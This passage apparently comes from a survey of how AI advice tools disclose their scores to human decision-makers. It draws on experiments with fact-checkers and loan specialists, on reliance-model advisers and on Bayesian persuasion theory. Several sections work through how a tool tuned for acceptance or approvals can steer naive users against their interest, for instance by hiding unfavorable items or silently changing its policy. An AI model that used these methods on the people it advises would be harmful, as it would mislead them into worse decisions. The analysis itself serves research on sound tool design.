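The stoplight policy sorts assessments into three groups, with cutoffs at 40 and 68 percent, and shows the average of each group. It did as well as full disclosure. The researchers did not test a show-or-withhold policy, but their results allow a prediction for one. Suppose a tool shows the exact assessment below 40 percent and from 68 percent up, and leaves the screen blank in between. This policy reveals more than the stoplight and less than full disclosure, so the curve puts its accuracy between 73.2 and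 73.5 percent. The prediction requires people to read the blank screen as 57 percent, which they can do only if they know the policy.

Two of the measured figures differ noticeably from the predictions. Accuracy under full disclosure was 1.2 points lower than in the first stage, although the policy was the same. Participants judged more statements in the second stage and worked faster, which may explain the drop.

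The other gap concerns the central assumption, that people and the AI use independent evidence. People without advice scored 68.9 percent, 1.6 points better than predicted. The prediction was V at 65 percent, which is how well people do on statements that the AI puts at 65 percent. But people without advice judged every kind of statement, including those about which the AI was confident, and these seem to be somewhat easier for people too. So the evidence that people and the AI used overlapped a little. If it had overlapped completely, people without advice would have scored 73.5 percent. The measured score is about a quarter of the way from the prediction to that figure.

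Agarwal and colleagues argue that the overlap doesn't change which policy is best. When evidence overlaps, accuracy may depend on the whole spread of assessments behind a signal, and the best policy is generally much harder to find. But if splitting a pooled signal into its parts still always helps people, full disclosure remains best for the cases they decide, and the data contain no evidence against this.

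The curve also predicted people's accuracy better than *algorithmic triage*, the usual way of dividing work between people and AI, which treats a person's accuracy on a given case as fixed. Based on the results of people without advice, triage would predict 61, 64 and 74 percent accuracy for the three stoplight groups. The curve predicted 73, 64 and 79 percent, and the measured accuracy of the first and third groups was 73 and 78 percent.

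### Overconfidence

People who override a confident AI may distrust it or trust themselves too much. V is the same curve in either case, so Agarwal and colleagues needed a further analysis to tell the two apart. They estimated how much each person's own evidence was worth from the answers people gave without advice. They then compared the way people combined that evidence with the AI assessment to the way a Bayesian would.

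People responded to the AI almost as strongly as they should have, but they responded far too strongly to their own evidence. Correcting only their neglect of the AI would have raised accuracy by 0.1 points, while correcting only their overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points. A full Bayesian would have gained 2.2 points. In the first stage, 29 percent of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true.

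The researchers also express this as weights. Bayes' rule gives each source of independent evidence a weight of 1. The participants in effect gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6. In an earlier study of professional radiologists, the weights were 0.26 and 0.87. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is a guess based on two studies that differ in many ways besides their participants.

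An alternative design would ask people for their judgment and let a computer combine it with the AI's. The researchers fitted a statistical model to combine the two as well as possible, and it was right 75.3 percent of the time. That is only 0.4 percentage points better than the best disclosure policy, which reached 74.9 percent without asking people for anything in advance.

### The same people with a stronger AI

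Once a designer has measured V, he can estimate the best policy for a new AI from its calibrated assessments alone, without running another experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier OpenAI model from mid-2026, with web search enabled, on a random sample of 5,000 of the statements.

| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything and see the exact assessment | Best mix | Share decided by people in the best mix |
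|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people who saw the assessments did slightly better than the AI alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they are predicted to do 3.4 points worse than the AI alone, because they would overrule a much better adviser. The best mix still leaves about one statement in seven to people, but most of these lie near the edges of the range from 33 to 69 percent, where people are only slightly better than the AI. People's contribution to accuracy falls from more than 2 points with GPT-4o to less than half a point with GPT-5.6 Sol.

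These figures assume that people would respond to a 90 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. People may well defer more to a newer model, or stop checking it. The measured accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol is also probably an underestimate. The researchers checked 20 statements on which it disagreed with the database and found the database label wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### When the designer wants compliance

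So far, the designer has wanted accurate answers. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best policy for a designer who only wants people to go along with the AI. Here, V(x) is the share of people who answer "true" when the assessment is above 50 percent and "false" when it is below.

The new curve is not convex, so pooling helps. The best policy without automation has two signals, one for assessments up to 52 percent and one for assessments of 53 percent or higher. Pooling a weak assessment, such as 55 percent, with one of 95 percent persuades more people to follow the weak one, as it did with the skeptical officer.

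Both calculations used the same participants, statements and AI, but the best policy went from revealing everything to sending one of two messages when the objective changed. A company that judges its tool by how often staff accept its advice may therefore conclude that coarse messages work best, even where exact scores would lead to better decisions.

A third objective was to bring people's stated probabilities as close to the truth as possible. The curve for that goal was convex, so full disclosure was again the best policy.

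### Loan specialists and a two-way message

The clearest evidence for coarse messages comes from an experiment that Dreyfuss and Hoong ran in October and early November 2024. They report results for 149 US loan officers, underwriters and processors, who averaged 12 years of experience. Each judged 50 real applications from the lender Home Credit, for which the researchers knew whether the borrower had repaid on time. About 66 percent of the borrowers had done so.

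For each application, the specialists saw the size of the loan, the yearly payment, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three credit scores. The researchers trained an AI model on about 300,000 Home Credit applications. It had access to everything the specialists saw and more. A correct approval and a correct rejection each earned 10 cents, so the specialists should have approved any applicant whose chance of repaying was above 50 percent. According to the theory in the previous section, the best cutoff is this same AI-only boundary of 50 percent.

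Every specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The exact AI score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The message with a 50 percent cutoff beat the exact score by 4 points and having no AI by 6. The other two cutoffs did no better than the exact score, so the coarser message helped only with the right cutoff. A person who approved every application would have been right 66 percent of the time.

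The specialists gave their own impressions a good deal of weight, although these didn't help to predict repayment once the AI score was known. The gain from the two-way message was largest for scores from 34 to 66 percent, where specialists made 66 percent of decisions correctly with the message, 58 percent with the exact score and 61 percent with no AI. As the theory of pooling predicts, more specialists followed the message "above 50" than followed a weak score such as 55. Many still overruled the message when their own impression was very strong.

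Specialists who saw the message also worked faster, taking about 43 seconds per application, 7 percent less than those who saw the exact score. When Dreyfuss and Hoong later let the specialists choose, 69 of the 149 preferred the exact score, 45 a two-way message and 35 no AI at all.

The size of the advantage over the exact score is less certain than its direction. It falls from 4 points to about 3 after adjusting for differences between the applications. Among only the specialists Dreyfuss and Hoong found through LinkedIn and Indeed, about two thirds of the sample, the gap was again 4 points, but the same adjustment reduced it to 1.8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

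### Personal cutoffs

The specialists differed widely in how they used the advice. Some almost always followed the two-way message, while others followed it only when their own impression was unclear. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each person's decisions to estimate how favorable an impression she needed to approve an application after each message. They also used data from similar specialists, since ten decisions per condition are too few for a reliable estimate. They then simulated how each person would do on 1,000 new applications under each cutoff.

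In the simulation, 55 percent of specialists did best with the cutoff at 50 percent, 30 percent with the cutoff at 70, and 15 percent with the cutoff at 30. Giving each person their best cutoff raised predicted accuracy by 2.5 points over giving everyone the same one. This prediction uses the same data that produced the model, and a cutoff that looks best after ten decisions may do so partly by chance. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, register a second trial that tests personal cutoffs directly. Its first stage records each loan officer's decisions under five conditions, and its second stage uses those decisions to set that officer's cutoffs.

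Agarwal and colleagues predicted much smaller gains from tailoring, never more than about half a point. They split their fact-checkers into halves by comprehension, past accuracy, effort or overconfidence and worked out a separate policy for each half. These groups were much broader than the individual cutoffs in the loan study, so finer tailoring might have achieved more.

### Why the two studies disagree about coarsening

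The results of the two experiments conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In both, the coarse signal did at least as well as the exact score, with a gain of 4 points at the loan desk (95 percent confidence interval about 0.7 to 7.3) and 0.2 points in fact-checking (about −0.8 to 1.2). But the fact-checking result rules out a gain as large as 4 points there, and there are good reasons to expect the two settings to differ.

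The most important difference is probably how much the person knows that the AI doesn't. The loan specialists had nothing to add, so they only needed to know whether a score was above 50 percent, which the two-way message conveyed. The fact-checkers could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, and their unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's, at 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. A fact-checker who has found a conflicting source needs to know whether the AI is 55 or 95 percent confident, and a two-way message would hide this from her.

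*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows that a well-meaning sender who coarsens information for a biased person can achieve the best possible decisions only if the categories are both *lossless* and *safe*. Lossless categories keep everything a perfect decision-maker would need, and safe ones lead the biased person to the right action despite the bias. At the loan desk, the split at 50 percent was lossless but not safe, because specialists still overruled the AI. The split closed only about a third of the gap between the 69.8 percent they achieved with the exact score and the 82 percent the AI alone would have reached. In fact-checking, a two-way split would not even be lossless.

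The studies also rest on different assumptions, and neither set includes the other. Agarwal and colleagues don't need Dreyfuss and Hoong's condition that a higher score never lowers a person's estimate. But Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that the assumption behind V fails when the evidence overlaps, as it did at their loan desk. A designer who measured V there with exact scores could find a convex curve and wrongly conclude that pooling can't help.

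Agarwal and colleagues offer their compliance calculation as a way to reconcile the results. If the AI knows everything the person knows, following it is the best decision, so a designer who wants accuracy should want compliance too. Their own data then favor a two-way signal, as the loan experiment did. But compliance and accuracy match only approximately, because the compliance objective counts every followed assessment equally, while the gain in accuracy depends on how confident the assessment is. Following an assessment of 52 percent makes a person right 52 percent of the time instead of 48, but following one of 90 percent makes her right 90 percent of the time instead of 10.

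Other differences between the experiments may matter too, though neither was designed to isolate them. The loan specialists were professionals, and if professionals do tend to discount outside advice, they have more to gain from a message that pools weak scores with strong ones. They also read a sentence beginning with "Yes" or "No", which is close to a recommendation, while the fact-checkers under the stoplight policy still saw a probability. Part of the 4-point gain may therefore come from a message that is easier to act on, as the faster decisions suggest. The stoplight policy also had three signals, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't test a two-signal version on people.

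In both studies, people left part of the AI's value unused. On loan decisions, the AI alone would have beaten specialists with the best message by 8 points. Dreyfuss and Hoong designed their method for organizations that must leave the final decision to a person, citing lenders' legal liability and the difficulty of defending an unexplained rejection in court. An otherwise similar bank without that constraint would do better to let the AI decide than to look for the best way to show its score.

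## Are advice policies that learn from human reliance persuasion schemes?

Dreyfuss and Hoong chose a personal cutoff for each loan specialist by estimating how that specialist responds to advice. Some computer scientists build the whole advice policy this way. They train software on people's past decisions, and it then chooses, case by case, whether to advise. In its full form, such a policy works in three steps:

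1. It takes the person's own decision on the case, or predicts it, and estimates how likely that decision is to be wrong.
2. It predicts how likely she is to accept advice that contradicts her. The statistical model that makes this prediction is a *reliance model*.
3. It compares her expected final decision with and without the advice, and shows the advice only if that improves it.

Suppose a loan officer is about to reject an applicant who the AI estimates has an 80 percent chance of repaying. Without advice, her decision has a 20 percent chance of being right. If there is a 50 percent chance that she accepts advice to approve the loan, this rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50 percent. In a yes-or-no decision where both errors are equally bad, contradicting her raises the chance of a right decision by a(2q − 1), where a is the chance that she accepts the advice and q is the chance that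 the advice is right.

### Predicting who is closer to the truth

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built an early advice policy without a reliance model. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 250 people estimated how likely defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested before it. A risk algorithm was closer to the actual outcome than the person in a third of the 6,250 estimates. Noti and Chen trained a second program to recognize those cases from the defendant's description, the person's estimate and the algorithm's estimate.

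In the experiment, 1,096 online workers each judged 50 defendants. For each defendant, they gave their own estimate first and could revise it only if the tool then showed advice. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared distance between the estimate and the outcome, which is 0 or 1, and the linear score is 1 minus the distance itself.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Cases with advice | Quadratic score | Linear score | Advice followed exactly |
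|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| Always | 100% | 0.770 | 0.578 | 31% |
| At random | 25% | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68% |
| When the trained policy chose | 37% | 0.781 | 0.622 | 74% |
| Only when it was in fact closer | 39% | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72% |

The trained policy beat constant advice on both measures, though only slightly on the quadratic score. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 and 0.60.

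Noti and Chen's definition of "closer" tilts such a policy towards leniency. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30 percent and the algorithm estimates it exactly. If a person's estimate is 50 percent, the algorithm's will be closer to the outcome whenever the defendant causes no trouble, which happens 70 percent of the time. If her estimate is 10 percent, the algorithm's will be closer only when he does cause trouble, which happens 30 percent of the time. A policy that learned this pattern would advise the person who guessed too high but not the one who guessed too low, although switching to 30 percent would improve either person's expected quadratic score by 0.04.

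The errors in the experiment fit this account. If every estimate above 30 percent counts as "high risk", people given constant advice wrongly labeled 38 percent of the harmless defendants high risk and missed 42 percent of the others. Those advised by the trained policy wrongly labeled 23 percent and missed 51 percent.

Noti and Chen kept the risk algorithm separate from the program that decides when to advise, so that the system could not learn to distort its risk estimates to influence people. But a policy can still move decisions in one direction by choosing which undistorted estimates to show, as in Bayesian persuasion.

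### Predicting whether she will listen

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) added a model of human reliance. Its program, TeamRules, searches for a set of if-then rules about the features of a case. The search weights each error by the probability that the person would accept the advice, and adds a penalty each time the advice contradicts the person, since a busy expert needs time to reconsider. Once trained, TeamRules advises only if one of its rules covers the case and the person has at least a 50 percent chance of accepting.

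They tested it on simulated people. On a set of loan applications, with contradictions costing nothing, the error rates were:

| Simulated person | Alone | With TeamRules | With rules that always advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice only where she often errs | 22.9% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Mostly accepts it where she often errs, but sometimes where she doesn't | 22.9% | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Accepts advice only where she never errs | 22.0% | 22.0% | 41.2% |

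The person in the first row uses advice well, so she does best when she always receives it, much as Blackwell's theorem would suggest. Advice can only hurt the person in the last row, and TeamRules learned to give none.

The revised version in Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), *The Value of AI Advice*, drops the 50 percent rule. It shows advice if

a × (expected loss from her decision − expected loss from the advice) > α

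where α is the cost of one contradiction and a depends on her confidence and on the confidence the tool displays. The designer chooses how much each kind of error costs. If α is zero, a drops out of the decision to show a given piece of advice, because advice that she ignores does no harm. The reliance model still affects which rules the program learns.

In one simulation, a doctor diagnoses heart disease correctly in 90 percent of men and 60 percent of women, but is almost certain of every diagnosis. Most of the patients are men, yet 65 percent of the diagnoses TeamRules contradicted were of women. It also learned more accurate and more confident rules for women, and the doctor accepted this advice nearly twice as often as advice from a tool trained only for accuracy. TeamRules goes further than Noti and Chen's policy because its training shapes both when it gives advice and what it recommends,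 partly according to what will convince the doctor.

### Advice on a sequence of decisions

In driving or a long game, advice on one decision changes the situation for the next. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) model a tool that at each step either recommends an action or defers, leaving the person to do what she would have done without advice. They represent reliance as a table of *adherence levels*, the probabilities that she follows each recommendation in each situation.

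How likely a person is to follow advice can affect what a tool should recommend, even if there is no penalty for giving advice. Suppose a fast road is worth 10 to a driver if she makes a difficult turn and 0 if she misses it, while the ordinary road is worth 6. She will miss the turn unless she follows the tool's advice to take it. The tool should recommend the fast road to a driver who always follows its advice, but to this driver only if she has more than a 60 percent chance of following its advice at the turn.

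The designer can also charge the tool a penalty for each piece of advice. Chen and colleagues prove that the tool then advises only when advising now, and as well as possible afterwards, is worth at least the penalty more than leaving the person alone for the rest of the task. The designer can therefore rank the moments at which advice matters most by raising the penalty step by step. One of their algorithms learns the adherence levels as it goes, starting from the assumption that the person will follow all advice and lowering its estimates as she ignores it.

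### The 2024 adviser as a persuasion problem

The 2024 version of TeamRules is the easiest of these systems to write in the terms of Bayesian persuasion.

| Persuasion model | TeamRules, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Sender | Whoever sets the training objective |
| State | What the tool can learn about the case from its features |
| Signals | A recommendation with a stated confidence, or silence |
| Receiver's own information | Her first decision and how sure she is of it |
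| Receiver's response | The reliance model's prediction |
| Sender's utility | Minus the cost of final errors and of contradictions |
| Commitment | Rules that stay fixed after training |

The weights that the objective gives to errors set the designer's threshold. In another of the simulations, a missed case of heart disease counts three times as much as a false alarm. Contradicting a doctor who sees no disease then reduces the expected loss whenever the probability of disease, p, is above one in four, because 3p is then greater than 1 − p.

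TeamRules learned to do this. It reduced the total loss from errors much more than the tool that always advised, but the simulated doctor made 17.6 percent more errors than she did alone, nearly all of them false alarms. Only 35 percent of the advice that contradicted her was right. The confidence displayed with that advice averaged 87 percent, because it measures how often a rule is right over all the patients it covers, including those on whom she already agrees. This adviser helps a doctor who considers a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm, but a doctor who minds both equally would do better without it and could not tell that from what her screen shows.

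This setup only partly matches the theory. For example, the designer sees the receiver's first decision before choosing a signal, whereas the bank in the earlier examples had to guess what an officer concluded from her interview. This makes the designer more powerful than the sender in the standard model.

The theory also assumes that the receiver knows the scheme. A search procedure finds a learned advice policy, so the designer may have no simple description of it to announce. Noti and Chen's participants learned only in general terms what their tool was doing. When it gave advice, the advice came with a statement that their current prediction was "likely to have high error".

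The designers also treat silence as neutral. The 2024 objective treats withholding advice as the same as recommending the person's own decision, although people can draw inferences from silence. Noti and Chen's experiment could not detect an immediate effect of these inferences, because participants could not revise their estimates when they received no advice.

The most important difference is in how people are assumed to respond to advice. Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver follows a recommendation only if the scheme behind it justifies doing so, which is why the prosecutor could win no more than 60 convictions. A reliance model has no such limit. It is fitted to how often people accepted advice while the data were being collected, usually under another policy, and it assumes they will keep accepting advice at that rate whatever the new policy does.

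### If the reward is acceptance

The effect of that assumption depends on the reward. Suppose an AI could contradict a loan officer in four kinds of case, with 100 cases of each. She is most open to advice where she is unsure, and the AI is also weak there.

| Kind of case | Chance that the contradiction is right | Chance that she accepts | Change in right decisions if shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to the AI | 90% | 20% | +16 |
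| Fairly clear | 70% | 40% | +16 |
| Nearly even | 55% | 70% | +7 |
| She is probably right | 40% | 80% | −16 |

A designer who wants right decisions, and ignores the downside of contradicting the officer, shows the advice in the first three kinds of case. The officer accepts 43 percent of it and makes 39 more right decisions than she would have made alone. A designer who wants as many acceptances as possible shows all the advice, which leads to 210 acceptances and 23 more right decisions. A designer who wants a high acceptance rate might show only advice that is more likely than not to be accepted, which is the advice in the last two kinds of case. The acceptance rate is then 75 percent, but the officer makes 9 more mistakes than she would have made alone.

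Even an accurate adviser can go wrong by showing only the advice people are likely to accept. The 50 percent rule in the 2022 version of TeamRules would allow advice only in the nearly even cases here, losing 32 of the 39 right decisions. Penalizing each contradiction works better. If the penalty is a tenth of that for an error, the tool should show advice in the first two kinds of case and withhold it in the third.

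A sophisticated officer would not accept advice at these rates. She should accept every contradiction from the policy that seeks right decisions, because 72 percent of them are right, and ignore those from the policy that seeks a high acceptance rate, because fewer than half are right. The designer's 75 percent lasts only until she works this out, which makes his reliance model out of date. Until then, the tool can leave her worse off.

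The fact-checking study showed a milder form of the same problem, in which a compliance objective turned full disclosure into a two-way message.

### What a better model of the person is worth

*Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) studies how much a more accurate model of the receiver's reliance helps a sender who wants her to take one particular action. The sender knows the truth but not the receiver's prior beliefs. Before he commits to a scheme, he may ask a simulator of her a few questions, each about what she would do if she saw a certain message under a certain scheme. Harris and colleagues suggest that the simulator could be a language model or a program trained on her past purchases. If the receiver is an AI agent, the sender might run a copy of her.

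With two states and two actions, the sender learns from each answer whether the receiver's belief is above or below some threshold. The sender can therefore use binary search, and k questions can sort receivers into as many as 2^k groups. Harris and colleagues also prove that the sender's best scheme never needs more than two messages, even when the sender is unsure of the receiver's belief.

In one example, the receiver acts when she believes the state is at least 50 percent likely. Her initial belief is 50 percent with probability 0.20, 40 percent with probability 0.01, 30 percent with probability 0.39, and 20 or 10 percent with probability 0.20 each. Without a sender, she would be right 71.9 percent of the time. The table gives the results of the sender's best scheme.

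| What the sender knows about her | How often she acts | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the spread of beliefs | 39.6% | 84.5% |
| One answer from the simulator | 48.1% | 80.0% |
| Two answers | 56.1% | 72.0% |
| Her exact belief | 56.2% | 71.9% |

Without the simulator, the sender does best by sending the "act" message whenever the state holds and a quarter of the time when it doesn't. This is just enough to convince someone who starts out 20 percent confident that the state holds. People who start out more confident get stronger evidence than they need to be convinced, and so they gain from the sender's messages. The simulator lets the sender tailor the messages to each person and remove that gain, leaving them no more accurate than they would be on their own.

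A designer who shares the person's goal needs a model of her only to work around her mistakes. The same model is more useful to a designer with other aims, because he can also use it to work out how little evidence it takes to persuade her.

The sender may not need a simulator. In Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, he learns what people privately know by watching what they do. Suppose a vendor knows who will repay a loan, and each loan officer forms a good impression of 60 percent of those who will and 30 percent of those who won't. A good impression doubles the odds of repayment, so an officer who approves loans at a 50 percent chance of repayment will approve after any message that by itself implies at least 33 percent. A bad impression multiplies the odds by 4/7, so she then needs a message that implies at least 64 percent. The vendor can't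 see the impressions, but if he tries messages of different strengths, the share of good borrowers approved will jump from 0 to 60 percent when the message implies 33 percent, and to 100 percent when it implies 64 percent. He can infer how strong the impressions are from where the jumps occur, and how common they are from the size of the jumps.

Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm uses a binary search to find such jumps, then settles on one scheme. Over T rounds, its total shortfall relative to a sender who knew everything from the start grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. The method requires that the receivers' private source stay the same throughout and be independent of the sender's signal once the state is fixed, and that the sender publicly announce his scheme in every round. Computing the final scheme can also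 take exponentially long. For a vendor with thousands of similar users, the number of rounds would probably be a smaller obstacle than any of these.

### Silence and later advice

Reliance models usually treat each case separately, but an October 2026 experiment suggests that withholding advice on one case changes how people respond to advice on the next. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make eight personal finance decisions with AI help and analyzed the answers of 455 of them. Each question had two good options. The AI advised roughly half the participants on every question. For the rest, it displayed "No advice available" on two of questions three through six. Everyone then received the same kind of advice on the last two questions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended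 option.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 percent in self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the drop among less confident participants was not. The effect depended on how skilled people believed they were, and their actual accuracy on the questions didn't predict it.

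Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted advice. On questions they first got wrong, experts with constant advice accepted 57 percent of it early in the experiment and 41 percent later, while acceptance among those who experienced abstention rose from 61 to 67 percent. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to a lighter mental burden, which the experts in the abstention group did report, but they estimate that this explains only about 2 percentage points of the increase, leaving most of it unexplained.

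Noti and Chen had seen a similar pattern, which they called a *scarcity effect*. Among participants who received advice at random, those who received less of it followed it more closely. Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether abstention made experts more confident in the AI's advice and found no sign that it did, although with only 115 self-rated experts the test could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group also differed in more than the amount of advice. In cases where the other group received no advice, the constant adviser always recommended switching to the other good option, even to people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no link between the number of these disagreements and later acceptance, but the needless corrections may still have made constant advice look worse than it otherwise would.

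The researchers told participants in the abstention group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but chose the silent cases at random to separate the experience of silence from the quality of any particular rule for withholding advice. The announced scheme was therefore not the real one, and a participant who took silence as a sign that she needed no help would have been mistaken.

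These results give a designer who wants correct decisions a reason to measure acceptance again after changing the policy, separately for confident and less confident users. A designer who is rewarded for acceptance could instead use them to withhold good advice from confident users on cases that matter little to him, so that they are more willing to follow advice on the cases he cares about.

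## What happens when the person does not know the policy?

If a person knows the policy behind the advice, the advice can't leave her worse off, on average, than having none. Many people who use advice software don't know its policy, particularly if a program learned it from past decisions. The advice can then leave them worse off on average, even if everything the tool displays is true.

### Two items in a file

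Suppose a loan desk handles risky applicants, of whom only 30 percent repay. The officer approves when she thinks the chance of repayment is at least 50 percent. Without help she rejects everybody and is right 70 percent of the time. A vendor's tool reads two items in each file, say the applicant's rent payments and bank balance. Each item is favorable for 75 percent of the applicants who will repay and 25 percent of those who will default. Among applicants who will repay, and likewise among those who won't, the two items are independent. Out of 160 applicants:

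| Favorable items | Will repay | Will default | Total | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 27 | 7 | 34 | 79% |
| One | 18 | 42 | 60 | 30% |
| Neither | 3 | 63 | 66 | 5% |

If the tool always shows both items, she approves the 34 applicants in the top row, or 21.25 percent of the 160. She is then right in 132 cases, or 82.5 percent.

The vendor earns a fee on each approval, so he wants more approvals. Against a sophisticated officer, his best policy is like the prosecutor's. He shows one favorable item for the 34 applicants who have two and for 50 of the 60 who have one, and leaves the screen blank for everyone else. Of the 84 applicants with an item on the screen, 42 will repay, which is just enough for her to approve them all. She approves 52.5 percent of applicants and is right 70 percent of the time, the same accuracy as without the tool.

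A *naive receiver* takes what she sees at face value and infers nothing from what is missing. When one favorable item appears, she applies Bayes' rule to that item alone:

0.3 × 0.75 / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 0.56

This is above her threshold, so the vendor can show her a favorable item whenever the file contains one. She approves 94 applicants, or 58.75 percent, and 49 of them default. She is right in 108 cases, or 67.5 percent, and would have done better without the tool. Her calculation would be correct if the tool had picked the item without regard to its content, but the tool picked it because it was favorable.

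The proof of the no-advice floor fails here because her beliefs no longer average to her prior. She puts the chance of repayment at 56 percent when she sees an item and leaves it at 30 percent when the screen is blank. These beliefs average about 45 percent, although only 30 percent of applicants repay. For the same reason, the limit on how often a sender can get a person to act, the prior divided by the threshold, no longer applies. That limit would be 60 percent in this example, and the vendor stays just below it only because the file is so short. If the file held ten such items and the tool showed a favorable one whenever it could, the naive officer would approve 96 percent of applicants and decide correctly about 34 percent of the time.

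### What the sender can get away with

We have assumed so far that the vendor can hide items but not invent them, and that he commits to a published policy when facing the sophisticated officer. Changing these assumptions greatly changes the outcome.

Suppose the vendor has made no commitment and nobody can check what the tool displays. This is *cheap talk*, the setting of Crawford and Sobel's model. The vendor would call every applicant's record excellent. A sophisticated officer knows this, ignores the tool and rejects everyone. Crawford and Sobel's central prediction is that cheap talk conveys more information as the two sides' interests move closer together.

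Now suppose the vendor can only leave evidence out, as in the models of Grossman and Milgrom, and isn't committed to a policy. He ends up telling the officer everything she needs to know. Say he starts with his best policy against a sophisticated officer. It leaves the screen blank for ten applicants who have one favorable item, and he now gains by showing that item. Once he does, a single item on the screen means a 48 percent chance of repayment, and the officer stops approving. The vendor can still win approval for the 34 applicants with two favorable items by showing both. After that, a single item can only come from an applicant who has just one, and she rejects him because his chance of repayment is 30 percent.

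If the sender stays silent in several cases, the person judges them all by their average, so the sender gains by revealing the best one. This lowers the average of the rest, and the process repeats until the person takes silence to mean the worst possible news. Economists call this *unraveling*.

| What binds the vendor | Sophisticated officer: approved | Sophisticated officer: right | Naive officer: approved | Naive officer: right |
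|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cheap talk) | 0% | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| He can hide items but not invent them | 21.25% | 82.5% | 58.75% | 67.5% |
| The same, and he is committed to a published policy | 52.5% | 70% | 58.75% | 67.5% |

The sophisticated officer does best when the vendor must show real items and cannot commit to hiding them. If the vendor can commit, she gets no benefit from the tool here. The naive officer doesn't react to the policy, so the vendor's commitment makes no difference to her.

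### A policy that can change overnight

If a vendor can update a deployed tool's rule without telling anyone, the theory treats the rule as equivalent to no commitment, even if the software applies it with perfect consistency between updates. The officer can react only to the rule she believes is in force. The vendor will therefore choose whatever rule gets the most approvals for each kind of file, given how officers currently respond. He would make the same choices if he decided case by case.

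If a vendor can change a tool without notice, the tool is closest to verifiable disclosure when it displays facts that the loan officer can look up in the file. When it displays only a score or a verdict, it is closer to cheap talk, although officers who see many cases will eventually learn whether applicants rated 90 percent repay 90 percent of the time. The commitment model fits best when the vendor publishes the policy and someone, such as an auditor with access to the tool's logs, would notice a departure from it.

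Experience with the tool doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an officer has correctly worked out that half the applicants with an item on the screen repay, so she approves them. The vendor then extends the policy, without telling her, to the ten applicants whose items he used to hide. She keeps approving applicants with an item on the screen, and her accuracy falls to 67.5 percent, the same as the naive officer's. The repayment rate among the applicants she approves drops only from 50 to 48 percent, and she would need more than 2,000 approved loans to distinguish that from chance. The share of blank screens is a better warning sign because it falls from 47.5 to about 41 percent, which would stand out after roughly 250 applications if the mix of applicants stayed the same.

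*Partial commitment* lies between full commitment and none. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, model a sender who publicly announces a rule for sending messages and then learns the state. With probability ρ, the message follows the announced rule. Otherwise, the sender chooses it privately after learning the state. The model becomes Bayesian persuasion when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0, it becomes cheap talk if messages can be false, or verifiable disclosure if they cannot.

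In the courtroom example, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. Suppose nobody can check the prosecutor's messages, and his announced rule binds him with probability ρ. Whenever he can revise a message, he sends "convict". Even if his announced rule is perfectly truthful, "convict" then covers all 30 guilty defendants and 70 × (1 − ρ) innocent ones. The judge follows the message only if that group includes at most 30 innocent people, so ρ must be at least 4/7, or about 57 percent. At or above that level, the prosecutor can get the same 60 convictions as with full commitment. He announces a more truthful rule than he would if fully committed, and his revisions produce the remaining false convictions. Below that level, the judge ignores him and convicts nobody.

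With verifiable messages, the prosecutor can prove guilt, prove innocence or stay silent. The blank-screen scheme described earlier hid guilty defendants among innocent ones. But whenever the prosecutor can revise, he proves guilt if he can and otherwise stays silent, so at most 30 × ρ guilty defendants get a blank screen, along with at least 70 × (1 − ρ) innocent ones. A blank screen can therefore lead to a conviction only if ρ is at least 70 percent. Below that, the judge learns whether each defendant is guilty.

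For an advice tool, ρ is the chance that the screen follows the policy the user was told about. In both versions of the courtroom example, a small loss of confidence makes the scheme collapse if it takes confidence below the cutoff, and otherwise makes no difference.

### Commitment in the laboratory

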